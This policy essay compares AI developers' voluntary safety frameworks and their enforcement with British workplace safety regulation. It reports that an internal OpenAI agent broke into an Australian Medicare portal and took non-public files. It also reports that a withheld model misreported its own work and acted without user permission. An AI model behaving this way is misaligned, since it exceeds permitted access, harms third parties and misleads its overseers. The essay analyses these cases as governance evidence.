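OpenAI makes a stricter promise about "Critical" capability, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. It will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which it would then have to put in place. But because OpenAI writes the standard, it decides how demanding the standard is and how soon the halt can end.

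### Would precise rules be the wrong rules?

Defenders of flexible wording can reply that nobody yet knows enough to write precise rules for a technology that changes so fast. A company that commits to an exact number too early may measure the wrong thing.

OpenAI's thresholds show how hard it is to choose a good number. OpenAI gives two tests for Critical ability in AI research. The first is whether AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Outsiders with the right data could check this, but OpenAI calls it a "lagging indicator", because by the time it is met, AI progress would already have been dangerously fast for months. The second test is whether OpenAI has "a superhuman research-scientist agent". This could give an earlier warning, though people will disagree about when a system qualifies. OpenAI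 sensibly uses both tests, and meeting either one is enough to cross the threshold.

Stelling and colleagues accept that some vagueness may be practical in such a young field. This excuse seems stronger for analysing and evaluating risk than for governing it. A company that copied the best existing practice in analysis and evaluation would score only 39%, which suggests that the industry does not yet know how to do it well. A company that did the same in governance would score 75%, but the median score is 20%. Companies need no new science to appoint a senior risk officer or have their internal auditors review AI safety, yet seven of the twelve frameworks do not mention internal audit of AI risks.

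Uncertainty is also a poor explanation when a company replaces a precise rule with a vague one. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI research speeding up dangerously, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". The company also changed a statement that it "will" update its safety arguments to say that it "may". xAI's draft framework also had specific danger thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability, and in August it published a final version without them.

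Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these companies' changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies were correcting poor numbers or escaping a constraint. Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause.

### Three powers in the same hands

A company can have flexible rules without being the only judge of what they mean. Barkett and colleagues object that the same organisations define, carry out and enforce the policies meant to restrain them. British law lets employers choose many of their own methods but gives other people the main powers over the rules.

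| Power | British workplace safety | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Parliament and ministers | OpenAI |
| Judging compliance | Inspectors and, in the end, the courts | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by its board |
| Changing the text | Parliament and ministers | OpenAI |

Governments can take over part of the first power without prescribing methods. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for Californian and European law, covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The threshold in the Preparedness Framework is thousands of casualties. OpenAI stopped tracking its models' ability to persuade under the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the newer document includes a similar category, "harmful manipulation", presumably because European rules require it. OpenAI still decides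 how much remaining risk is "acceptable", a word that leaves it as much discretion as "sufficiently" does.

The power to interpret a rule matters whenever the rule has two possible meanings. When readers found two meanings in Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, Anthropic itself chose the one that set a threshold AI would probably take longer to reach. It may have intended that meaning all along, but a court would have heard the case for the other one before deciding.

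In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) sets out three conditions for accountability. Others must be able to observe what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to make it justify itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. OpenAI partly meets the first condition by promising to publish its test results and its reasons for major releases. Under its voluntary framework, only its own board can demand justification and impose consequences.

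A company's power to amend its own rules weakens every promise in them. Someone who promises to repay a friend by June cannot move the date to December without the friend's consent. AI companies make their promises to the public, but the public cannot refuse an amendment. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI used to say that it would release no model above "medium risk", but since April 2025 it has been willing to consider releasing "high risk" models if it has taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since good safeguards could bring the risk back down, but OpenAI did not need anyone else's consent to make it.

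OpenAI has accepted some limits on how it amends its newer document. When it makes an important change, it presents the change to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, and publishes it, with reasons, within 30 days. This will make it easier for outsiders to tell whether a change corrects a rule or weakens it. But they may find out late, because OpenAI could loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later.

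California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine makes a company's promises more credible, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague, because it is hard to prove that a vague promise has been broken. A British employer gains much less from a vague safety policy, because the Health and Safety Executive can prosecute the employer for failing in its general duty to keep people safe, whatever the policy says.

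## Do companies keep safety promises that no law compels them to keep?

A company might keep an unenforceable safety promise because doing so costs little, because outsiders would notice a breach, or because it expects a breach to lead to legislation. Before 1974, Britain relied on voluntary action for part of its workplace safety policy, and officials measured some of the results.

### Safety committees before and after a threat

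The British government had encouraged firms to set up joint safety committees of managers and workers since 1927. In 1956 the National Joint Advisory Council, on which unions and employers advised the Minister of Labour, called for more of them, but firms did not have to set them up. Sirrs quotes the chief inspector of factories complaining in 1961 that "too many firms still have no safety organisation whatever". A 1964 survey found that the largest firms, supposedly the best organised, had fewer committees than in 1956.

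The TUC had supported the voluntary approach until then, but that year it called for a law. The British Employers' Confederation, the CBI's predecessor, replied that a law would undermine existing voluntary work and encourage firms to do only the minimum. The Ministry of Labour had come to regard industry's commitment as "open to serious doubt". In July 1966 it told Parliament that progress had been "extremely disappointing" and that, unless firms did better over the next few years, the minister would seek power to compel them at the next major revision of the Factories Act. The number of committees rose 69%, from 5,826 in 1966 to 9,847 in 1969.

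Sirrs concludes that voluntary efforts alone had "demonstrably failed" and needed the threat of a law to work. The timing supports him, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the rise the threat caused. Reported accidents had jumped by almost a third in 1964, which gave firms another reason to act. From 1965 the government also paid the safety charity RoSPA to help develop safety organisation in each region. The 1964 finding covered only the largest firms, so we can't tell from it whether the national total was already rising before the minister's warning. A better test would compare industries that faced the threat with similar ones that did not, but ministers threatened all factories at once.

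The figures also count committees without measuring what they did. A firm that wanted to avoid legislation could set up a committee that met every few months and changed nothing. The chief inspector had complained in 1961 that safety arrangements, where they existed, were often "ineffectual".

The episode counts against the employers' prediction that compulsion would undermine voluntary effort, since voluntary committees multiplied once compulsion looked likely. The threat of compulsion was serious. Barbara Castle introduced a bill that would have required a committee in any workplace of more than 100 people if its safety representatives asked for one, but the bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 1970 election.

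### Accidents that factories did not report

Firms could ignore the advice about committees, but they had a legal duty to report certain accidents to the Factory Inspectorate. In the early 1960s officials noticed that workers' claims for industrial injuries benefit outnumbered the non-fatal accidents that factories reported. In October 1962 two ministries compared the two sets of records, allowing for accidents that factories did not have to report, and found that factories had reported fewer than 60% of the accidents they should have. The government sent factories a leaflet about the duty, but a second survey two years later found that they were still failing to report 40%, and that factories with fewer than 100 workers were failing to report half.

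Those small factories employed a third of the factory workforce. If they also had a third of the accidents, larger factories must have failed to report about 35% of theirs, so the underreporting was not limited to small firms with nobody to do the paperwork.

Some employers did not know about the duty to report accidents, and others may have ignored it. The law was easy to obey, but inspectors could rarely tell when employers broke it, because an unreported accident leaves little evidence. The ministries could measure the underreporting only because injured workers had their own reason to fill in a form.

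Ministers never used their power under the 1974 Act to require companies to publish accident figures in their annual reports, and Parliament repealed that power in 1985. The figures would have let investors and job applicants compare companies. According to Myers, HSE has encouraged companies to publish such figures voluntarily. Companies had little reason to fear the power once ministers had left it unused for years. In 1966, by contrast, the minister had no power over safety committees but made firms believe that he might get it.

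### The White House commitments

AI companies made their first major set of promises to a government in July 2023, when seven of them agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House did not set up a system for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the sixteen companies had kept their commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 specific points taken from the original wording and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024. They gave a company one mark for each point on which they found enough evidence, and none otherwise. Two researchers scored each company independently, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480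 judgments, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Apple 13%. The table gives the average for each commitment.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Publish reports on models' abilities, limits and safety | 64% |
| Do research on risks to society | 55% |
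| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Have people attack models to find their weaknesses | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges and educate the public | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The last figure depends on Palantir, a data company. In one place the paper lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero for protecting model weights, but in another it gives Palantir full marks.

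The 92% for marking audio and images overstates how well companies kept this promise, because half of them produced neither and received full credit by default. But the companies that did produce them still averaged 84%. Many followed a labelling standard that the industry had developed jointly, so each could keep the promise without fearing that its rivals would break it.

The companies' reporting shows more clearly which kinds of openness they prefer. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps promote them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published the results of safety evaluations. Only Anthropic and OpenAI received credit for sharing private information with the government, because each had signed an agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute access to its models.

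These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, yet only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The problem is worst for protecting weights, because a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. Still, at least one company disclosed something on each of the three security points, so some openness was possible.

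Other choices made the scores more generous. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for a helpful step even if they also did something that undermined it. Meta got the mark for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

The July 2023 commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company whose models never passed that level could argue that it had no obligations under them, but Wang and colleagues scored every company's leading model. Some of the low scores may therefore belong to companies that broke no promise.

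The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%. The members attract the most public attention, which may have encouraged them to keep their word. But they are also large companies that build the kind of models the White House had in mind, and might have done much of this work anyway. Finding out would have required a record of what each company was doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to show what they have changed.

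Without such reports, each company can decide for itself that it has kept its promises. Salesforce took credit for paying people who found security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material that anyone could read, but Wang and colleagues thought the promise required more than that.

### Who met the Seoul deadline?

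The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Shortly after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not done everything they had promised.

The number of signatories later grew to twenty. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of them had not published a framework by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. The eight included all three Chinese signatories: Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.ai.

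The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) had seven experts grade nine companies on information gathered up to 3 June 2026. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, had still not published a framework, and the index recommended that Mistral publish a full one. Both companies were sixteen months late in keeping a promise that cost very little compared with training a model. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed, had no framework either, so signing seems to have made little difference to the Chinese companies in the index.

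The companies that did publish may have been responding to the law. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI issued fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. That resembles the rise in British safety committees after 1966, and the evidence has similar weaknesses. Developers also rewrite their frameworks when they release stronger models, and a longer document is not necessarily stricter. The institute judged that the fuller frameworks had "weak teeth". Mistral does not fit the legal explanation, since it is based in France and faced the European law from the start.

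The signatories promised to hold back a model whose risks they could not contain, which could cost them far more than publishing a document. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios wrote in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative in place. No company offered to pause first, though Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing down together if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

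### Missing risk assessments

Companies have also left gaps in their safety reports after the law began to require them to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI said in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, that it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI.

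*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had published tests of the models under its older Preparedness Framework and had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for its hacking ability, which suggests it was not trying to hide every danger. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. If so, it could have published them with little effort, though doing so might have been embarrassing.

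This was an improvement on British accident reporting in that outsiders noticed the missing tiers within days of the GPT-6 Astra release. They could do so because OpenAI publishes a safety report with each model, which anyone can compare with the framework. Readers can check less of what companies say about tests by outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers' reports often mention these evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods, and that by some analyses the quality of such reporting has declined.

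### Telling people when something goes wrong

Accidents are harder for outsiders to see than missing documents. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose unintended behaviour by its models. It came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). By mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported.

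OpenAI has disclosed more than any law is known to have forced it to, and some of its reports were embarrassing. But it decides which cases to report, and the public learned about many of them months after they happened.

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from one government institute, it broke into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what happened next.

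After a review of billions of agent runs, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days after recording the breach. It sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. The agency noticed the email the next afternoon and took four more days to confirm the flaw was real. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

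The first delay was a failure to notice the breach, and better monitoring might have shortened it. During the second, OpenAI knew about the breach but the affected agency did not. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to investigate, but the agency could not repair the flaw until it knew about it, and someone else might have found the same way in. The Australian government's own delay of nine days was much shorter, but still slow for news of this kind.

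According to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected. Albanese said the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information, SBS News reports in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

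OpenAI had not clearly broken a promise. In 2023 it had told the White House that it would "work toward" sharing information about safety risks with companies and governments, but it set no deadline and did not say which governments. OpenAI also deserves some credit, since Services Australia seems to have learned about the breach only because the company looked for it and reported it. But depending on companies to report their own incidents is also worrying, because nobody has a second set of records that would show what share they disclose. The British ministries could compare factories' reports with workers' benefit claims.

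### Which promises hold?

The table compares these cases. Whether a promise was cheap to keep or easy to check is a matter of judgment, so the entries are rough.

| Promise or duty | Cheap to keep? | Easy for outsiders to check? | Backed by law or a threat of it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British safety committees, 1956–64 | Fairly | Yes, with a survey | No | Fewer in the largest firms |
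| British safety committees, 1966–69 | Fairly | Yes, with a survey | Yes, a threat | Up 69% |
| Reporting factory accidents, early 1960s | Yes | No | Yes, a law | 40% missing |
| Publishing safety evaluations, 2023–24 | Yes, once done | Yes | Hardly | 5 of 16 companies |
| Publishing a framework, 2024–25 | Yes | Yes | In some places | 12 of 20 companies |
| Pausing alone if a model is too dangerous | No | Partly | Hardly | Four leading developers weakened or dropped the pledge |

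Evidently, companies do not reliably keep a promise just because it is easy to keep, publicly visible or backed by a threat of law. Factories broke a law that was easy to obey because inspectors could not see the accidents they did not report. Eight AI companies missed a deadline even though their promise was easy to keep and anyone could see that they had broken it. Most plausibly, companies keep promises best when outsiders can both see a failure and act on it. However, only the safety committees let us compare the same promise with and without a threat, and other things also changed in those years.

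OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this pattern less well. The model was more capable than its predecessors, and OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

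Giving up a finished model is expensive, so OpenAI plainly does sometimes act on safety even when doing so loses money. But its customers had their own reasons to avoid an agent that misled them about its work, so this was an easier sacrifice than one that protects only people who aren't customers. OpenAI also announced the decision less than a week after Albanese's speech, when governments and journalists were watching it closely.

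## How much enforcement does self-regulation need?

British safety inspectors have long had the power to prosecute companies, but they rarely use it. In the 1960s the sociologist W. G. Carson surveyed several years of the Factory Inspectorate's work. Inspectors had formally recorded about 3,800 breaches of the law on 687 occasions, and had prosecuted on 10 of those occasions, or 1.5%. The maximum fine for an offence likely to cause death or injury was £300. If courts had imposed that maximum for one offence in each prosecution, the fines would have averaged about £4 across the 687 occasions.

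The worst offenders probably faced higher odds of prosecution, since inspectors presumably chose the worst cases. But £4 would not have persuaded anyone to buy a machine guard, so the system relied on firms wanting to comply or inspectors talking them into it.

### Persuasion before prosecution

Carson's figures appear in the Law Commission's *Strict Liability and the Enforcement of the Factories Act 1961*. The Law Commission, which reviews English law, had asked legal scholars at the University of Kent to find out how inspectors enforced the Act. The scholars finished in December 1969, five months before the government appointed the Robens committee. They studied about 50 firms in two of the inspectorate's 101 districts and watched some 15 trials. They called their conclusions tentative.

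They found that an inspector would arrive without warning, tour the factory with a manager and point out what was wrong. The firm then received a form letter listing matters that "required your attention". If the inspector trusted the firm to act, the next visit might not come for four years. Otherwise the inspector planned a check visit, usually three to six months later. If the firm had still done nothing, the inspector might send a sterner letter mentioning prosecution. The inspector recommended going to court only when several visits and letters had failed, or when an accident had revealed a serious breach.

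Inspectors had practical reasons for this compliance-based enforcement. About 400 of them covered some 200,000 factories, or 500 each. In 1968 they thoroughly inspected about 80,000 factories and sites, investigated 25,000 accidents and complaints, and brought proceedings against more than 900 firms. They found several offences in almost every general inspection, so prosecuting every offence would have left them little time for inspections.

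The Robens committee added that prosecution was a slow way to fix a known danger, because the inspector had to investigate, warn the firm and wait for a trial that might end in a small fine. The committee was right, and the improvement and prohibition notices in the 1974 Act were a good solution. Before then, an inspector had to ask a court to stop a dangerous process.

### Did persuasion make safety offences seem less criminal?

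Carson thought that the inspectors' leniency had shaped what people counted as a crime. In 1833 the first four inspectors had to police about 3,000 textile mills. Carson argued that law-breaking was so common among mill owners that the inspectors could not treat them all as criminals without condemning much of a respectable class. They prosecuted a few and reasoned with the rest. Over time, in a process Carson called the conventionalisation of factory crime, inspectors, magistrates and the public came to see breaches of safety law as a normal part of running a business.

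In 1969, the Kent scholars similarly saw that neither the inspectors nor the employers regarded most breaches as "criminal offences in any ordinary sense". The Robens committee agreed, and wrote that traditional ideas of criminal law did not fit most such infringements. Carson would have replied that the committee had mistaken the way people habitually treated the offences for something inherent in them. In the 1980s, the police usually prosecuted people they caught breaking the law.

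If Carson is right, inspectors rarely prosecute because the offences do not seem criminal, and the lack of prosecutions keeps them from seeming criminal. But many of the breaches were minor. The Kent scholars reported a widespread view that nobody could run a business without sometimes breaking the letter of the law, and if every factory owner is an offender, the authorities cannot treat them all as criminals. Carson's argument is much more persuasive about breaches that could have killed someone.

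The same ambiguity affects AI. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving required risk ratings out of its safety reports, some readers probably saw an offence and others a clerical lapse. The first few cases that officials pursue or ignore may determine which view becomes normal.

### Three views of how to enforce safety law

In 1990 and 1991 Keith Hawkins, who had studied how inspectors control pollution, debated prosecution with the sociologists Frank Pearce and Steve Tombs in the *British Journal of Criminology*. Pearce and Tombs accused Hawkins and other researchers of accepting a flattering view of companies, in which most obey the law and only a few rogues need punishing. They thought companies would break safety law whenever it was profitable, so inspectors should police them more strictly. Hawkins defended persuasion because an inspector wants a particular machine made safe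 and has to deal with the same managers again next year. Managers who are treated as criminals may stop volunteering information and turn to their lawyers.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a compromise in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The regulator starts with advice, moves to warnings and fines if the company does not respond, and in the worst cases stops it from operating, for instance by revoking its licence. Braithwaite calls this last step incapacitation because it takes away the company's ability to do harm. Most cases should end with advice, since a company has a reason to listen if it knows that harsher steps come next.

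Each view depends on different facts.

| Approach | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Persuasion (Hawkins) | Most breaches come from ignorance or inattention, and managers tell inspectors more when they do not fear prosecution |
| Stricter prosecution (Pearce and Tombs) | Companies weigh costs, inspectors can find and prove the breaches, and courts impose penalties large enough to matter |
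| A ladder (Ayres and Braithwaite) | Inspectors come back, can tell real cooperation from a show of it, and are able and willing to use the higher rungs |

The ladder looks like the best of the three because it does not assume that all companies are alike. The regulator advises well-meaning companies and fines calculating ones. But this requires more from the regulator than the other two. Suppose a safeguard costs a company £100,000, and an inspector who finds it missing gives a warning. If there is a 50% chance that the inspector returns and prosecutes, a company that cares only about money will install the safeguard if the fine is more than £200,000. If staff cuts reduce the chance to 20%, the fine must exceed £500,000.

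This company also has no financial reason to install the safeguard before it is warned, because a first offence brings no fine. That may be tolerable when the missing safeguard is a handrail. If a first offence could kill thousands of people, the regulator should start with something stricter than a warning, as Britain does by requiring a licence before certain hazardous work begins.

Tombs and Whyte also object that, in practice, governments encourage the persuasion Braithwaite recommended but discourage the severe penalties he wanted behind it. Inspectors who never escalate to penalties are left with persuasion alone, and companies no longer believe the threat.

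### How British enforcement declined

Tombs and Whyte looked for regulatory degradation, the decay they expect when inspectors and unions stop pressing employers. They used official policy documents and enforcement statistics from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), covering about twelve years, including the first eleven of the Labour government elected in 1997.

HSE prosecutions halved between 1999/2000 and 2007/08. Most of the fall came in two years, from 2003/04 to 2005/06, when they dropped by 38%. Inspectors may at first have been replacing prosecutions with quicker remedies, as they seem to have issued more improvement and prohibition notices. But from 2002/03 to 2007/08 the number of notices also fell, by 42%. Improvement notices, the mildest formal step an inspector can take, fell by 44%.

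Some of the paper's percentages are inconsistent. It reports that improvement notices rose by 46% over five years and then fell by 44%, yet ended the whole period 2% higher than they began. Those changes would have left them 18% lower. The most likely explanation is that Tombs and Whyte calculated the rise as a share of the later, higher number, which would make the true rise about 85% and leave the fall correct. Either way, both prosecutions and notices were declining by the end of the period.

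HSE's staff also fell by 12%, from 4,282 in April 2002 to 3,753 in April 2008, by Tombs and Whyte's count, which allows for staff who had moved to other bodies. The number of frontline inspectors fell by 12% too, from 1,508 in 2003 to 1,333 in 2008. The government had cut HSE's grant in real terms in each year after 2001/02. In 2005 the Hampton Review, which the Treasury had set up to reduce the burden of regulation on business, recommended that regulators cut inspections by up to a third. That year, HSE's parent body promised a 33% cut.

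Staff numbers fell much less than prosecutions, so the cuts cannot fully explain the decline. Tombs and Whyte think the political climate made inspectors reluctant to prosecute. One inspector told them that "being a good thief taker counts for nothing". They draw on Hawkins's later study of HSE, *Law as a Last Resort* (2002), in which he recognised that HSE was vulnerable to changes in the economic and political climate. This is awkward for defenders of persuasion, because inspectors with wide discretion can also yield to pressure without breaking any rule.

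Tombs and Whyte do not claim to show that any particular political decision caused the fall, nor do they claim that more workers died because of it. They consider British injury figures, even those for deaths, too flawed for that kind of analysis. Spence, by contrast, thinks the figures for deaths are reliable.

HSE's own audit is evidence against the explanation that inspectors prosecuted less because companies were breaking the law less. *A crisis of enforcement* (Tombs and Whyte, 2008) reports that HSE reviewed 126 randomly chosen investigations in July 2006. Seven had led to prosecution, but the auditors concluded that 19 should have. The wrongly dropped cases included one death and six major injuries. The sample is small, but it suggests that HSE was prosecuting little more than a third of the cases that met its own standards.

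In 2006/07, Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigated only 10.5% of the major injuries reported to it and left 62% of amputations uninvestigated.

### Has enforcement recovered?

It has declined further on most measures since 2008. The table's staffing figures come from a freedom of information request by the union Unite, reported by Morby (2017) in *HSE inspector numbers fall by 25%*. The inspection figures are from O'Neill (2026), *HSE is broke*, in the campaigning magazine *Hazards*. The prosecution figures are from the British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year* and from HSE.

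| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline inspectors | 1,311 (2010) | 980 (end of 2016) | −25% |
| Inspections | 20,200 (2014/15) | 13,200 (2024/25) | −35% |
| Prosecutions | 361 (2018/19) | 246 (2024/25) | −32% |

HSE had the equivalent of 899 full-time inspectors in October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in the Department for Work and Pensions' *Health and Safety Executive* (2025). That total includes trainees and managers, and only 666 do the main work of visiting workplaces. Definitions have changed, so these numbers can't be directly compared with the 2008 count, but HSE clearly has far fewer inspectors than it did then. Its chief executive told MPs in 2025 that it had been "under considerable financial pressure" and had found £100 million in savings since 2010.

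Local councils, which inspect most shops, offices and restaurants, cut back even more. Tombs reports in an article for The Open University that councils' preventive safety inspections fell by 96% between 2003/04 and 2014/15, and their prosecutions by 60%.

The decline in HSE prosecutions may have ended. They reached a low of 216 in 2022/23, and Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the latest annual total at 250. Since 2022, HSE's lawyers, rather than its inspectors, have decided which cases to take to court, according to *An inspection of legal casework in the Health and Safety Executive* (2025). This separates investigating a company from prosecuting it, so an inspector who has spent years persuading a manager no longer makes the final decision on whether to prosecute.

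In 2024/25, HSE secured convictions against 96% of the defendants it prosecuted, and the courts imposed over £33 million in fines. The average was about £140,000 per conviction, much more than in Carson's time and enough to matter to a small firm. HSE also issued more than 4,400 notices, about 18 for every prosecution, up from roughly seven in 2006/07. British enforcement therefore now relies mainly on notices, backed by a small number of prosecutions that can lead to large fines.

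The longer comparison is more striking. According to Hansard (1974), the Factory Inspectorate alone prosecuted 1,812 people and firms in 1973, about seven times HSE's recent total. The comparison is also less exact, because Britain had many more factories then and the inspectorate could not issue notices instead of prosecuting. Even so, the old system, which critics called too lenient in 1972, prosecuted many more offenders than its replacement does now.

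### Did weaker enforcement cost lives?

Deaths from accidents at work kept falling while HSE prosecuted and inspected less, down to 126 in the year to March 2026. If enforcement were the main thing preventing these deaths, the number should have risen. O'Neill points instead to work-related illness, which affected a record 1.9 million people in 2024/25. But about half of them had stress, depression or anxiety, which have many causes, and workers may have become more willing to report these conditions.

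National totals cannot settle the matter because they do not show what would have happened with more inspectors. Comparing similar workplaces is a better test, but nobody seems to have done this for the Robens committee. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson later made such a comparison in California for *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). The three economists compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that the state's safety inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar workplaces that the inspectors could have chosen but did not. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no sign of lost jobs or sales.

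This is good evidence that inspection works, and that the Robens committee was too pessimistic about getting more from it. The effect is moderate, which fits the British record. Deaths can fall even when a country cuts inspections, because technology and the decline of heavy industry also reduce them, but more people get hurt than if the inspectors had come. The experiment provides less evidence about prosecution, since inspectors advised and penalised the same firms. It provides almost no evidence about rare disasters, which happen at too few workplaces for researchers to compare.

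### What now stands behind AI safety frameworks?

Until 2025, developers' safety frameworks had almost no legal backing. Several governments have since made parts of them legal requirements. Williams and Freund describe the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. A developer with over $500 million in annual revenue that trains the largest models must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can sue a developer for failing to meet these requirements or lying about them, and a court can impose up to $1 million per violation.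 California does not appear to have fined anyone under the law yet, despite the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI. If a court upheld the three violations the group alleged, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million.

California's law enforces the framework that a company publishes to comply with it, which may not be the company's best-known framework. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. Breaking a promise that appears only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy might therefore not violate the law.

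New York's RAISE Act makes similar demands but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027, so nobody has used these powers yet.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Its voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, which includes writing a safety framework and sending it to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine one that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is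 higher. The Commission gained the power to fine in August 2026 and does not appear to have fined a frontier developer so far.

Companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Because the Accord's commitments are voluntary, a company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment and government disapproval, but no fine.

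The American government took its strongest action against a frontier developer under export law, not an AI safety law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Companies have little choice but to obey such orders, because wilfully breaking American export law can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

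That same month President Trump had signed an order for a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any intention to license AI, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is a licensing system in practice.

### The missing rungs

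These powers fit on Ayres and Braithwaite's ladder, with Britain's workplace law for comparison.

| Rung | British workplaces | Frontier AI in the United States | Frontier AI in the European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and voluntary promises | HSE inspectors | White House Accord; voluntary testing before release | Code of Practice |
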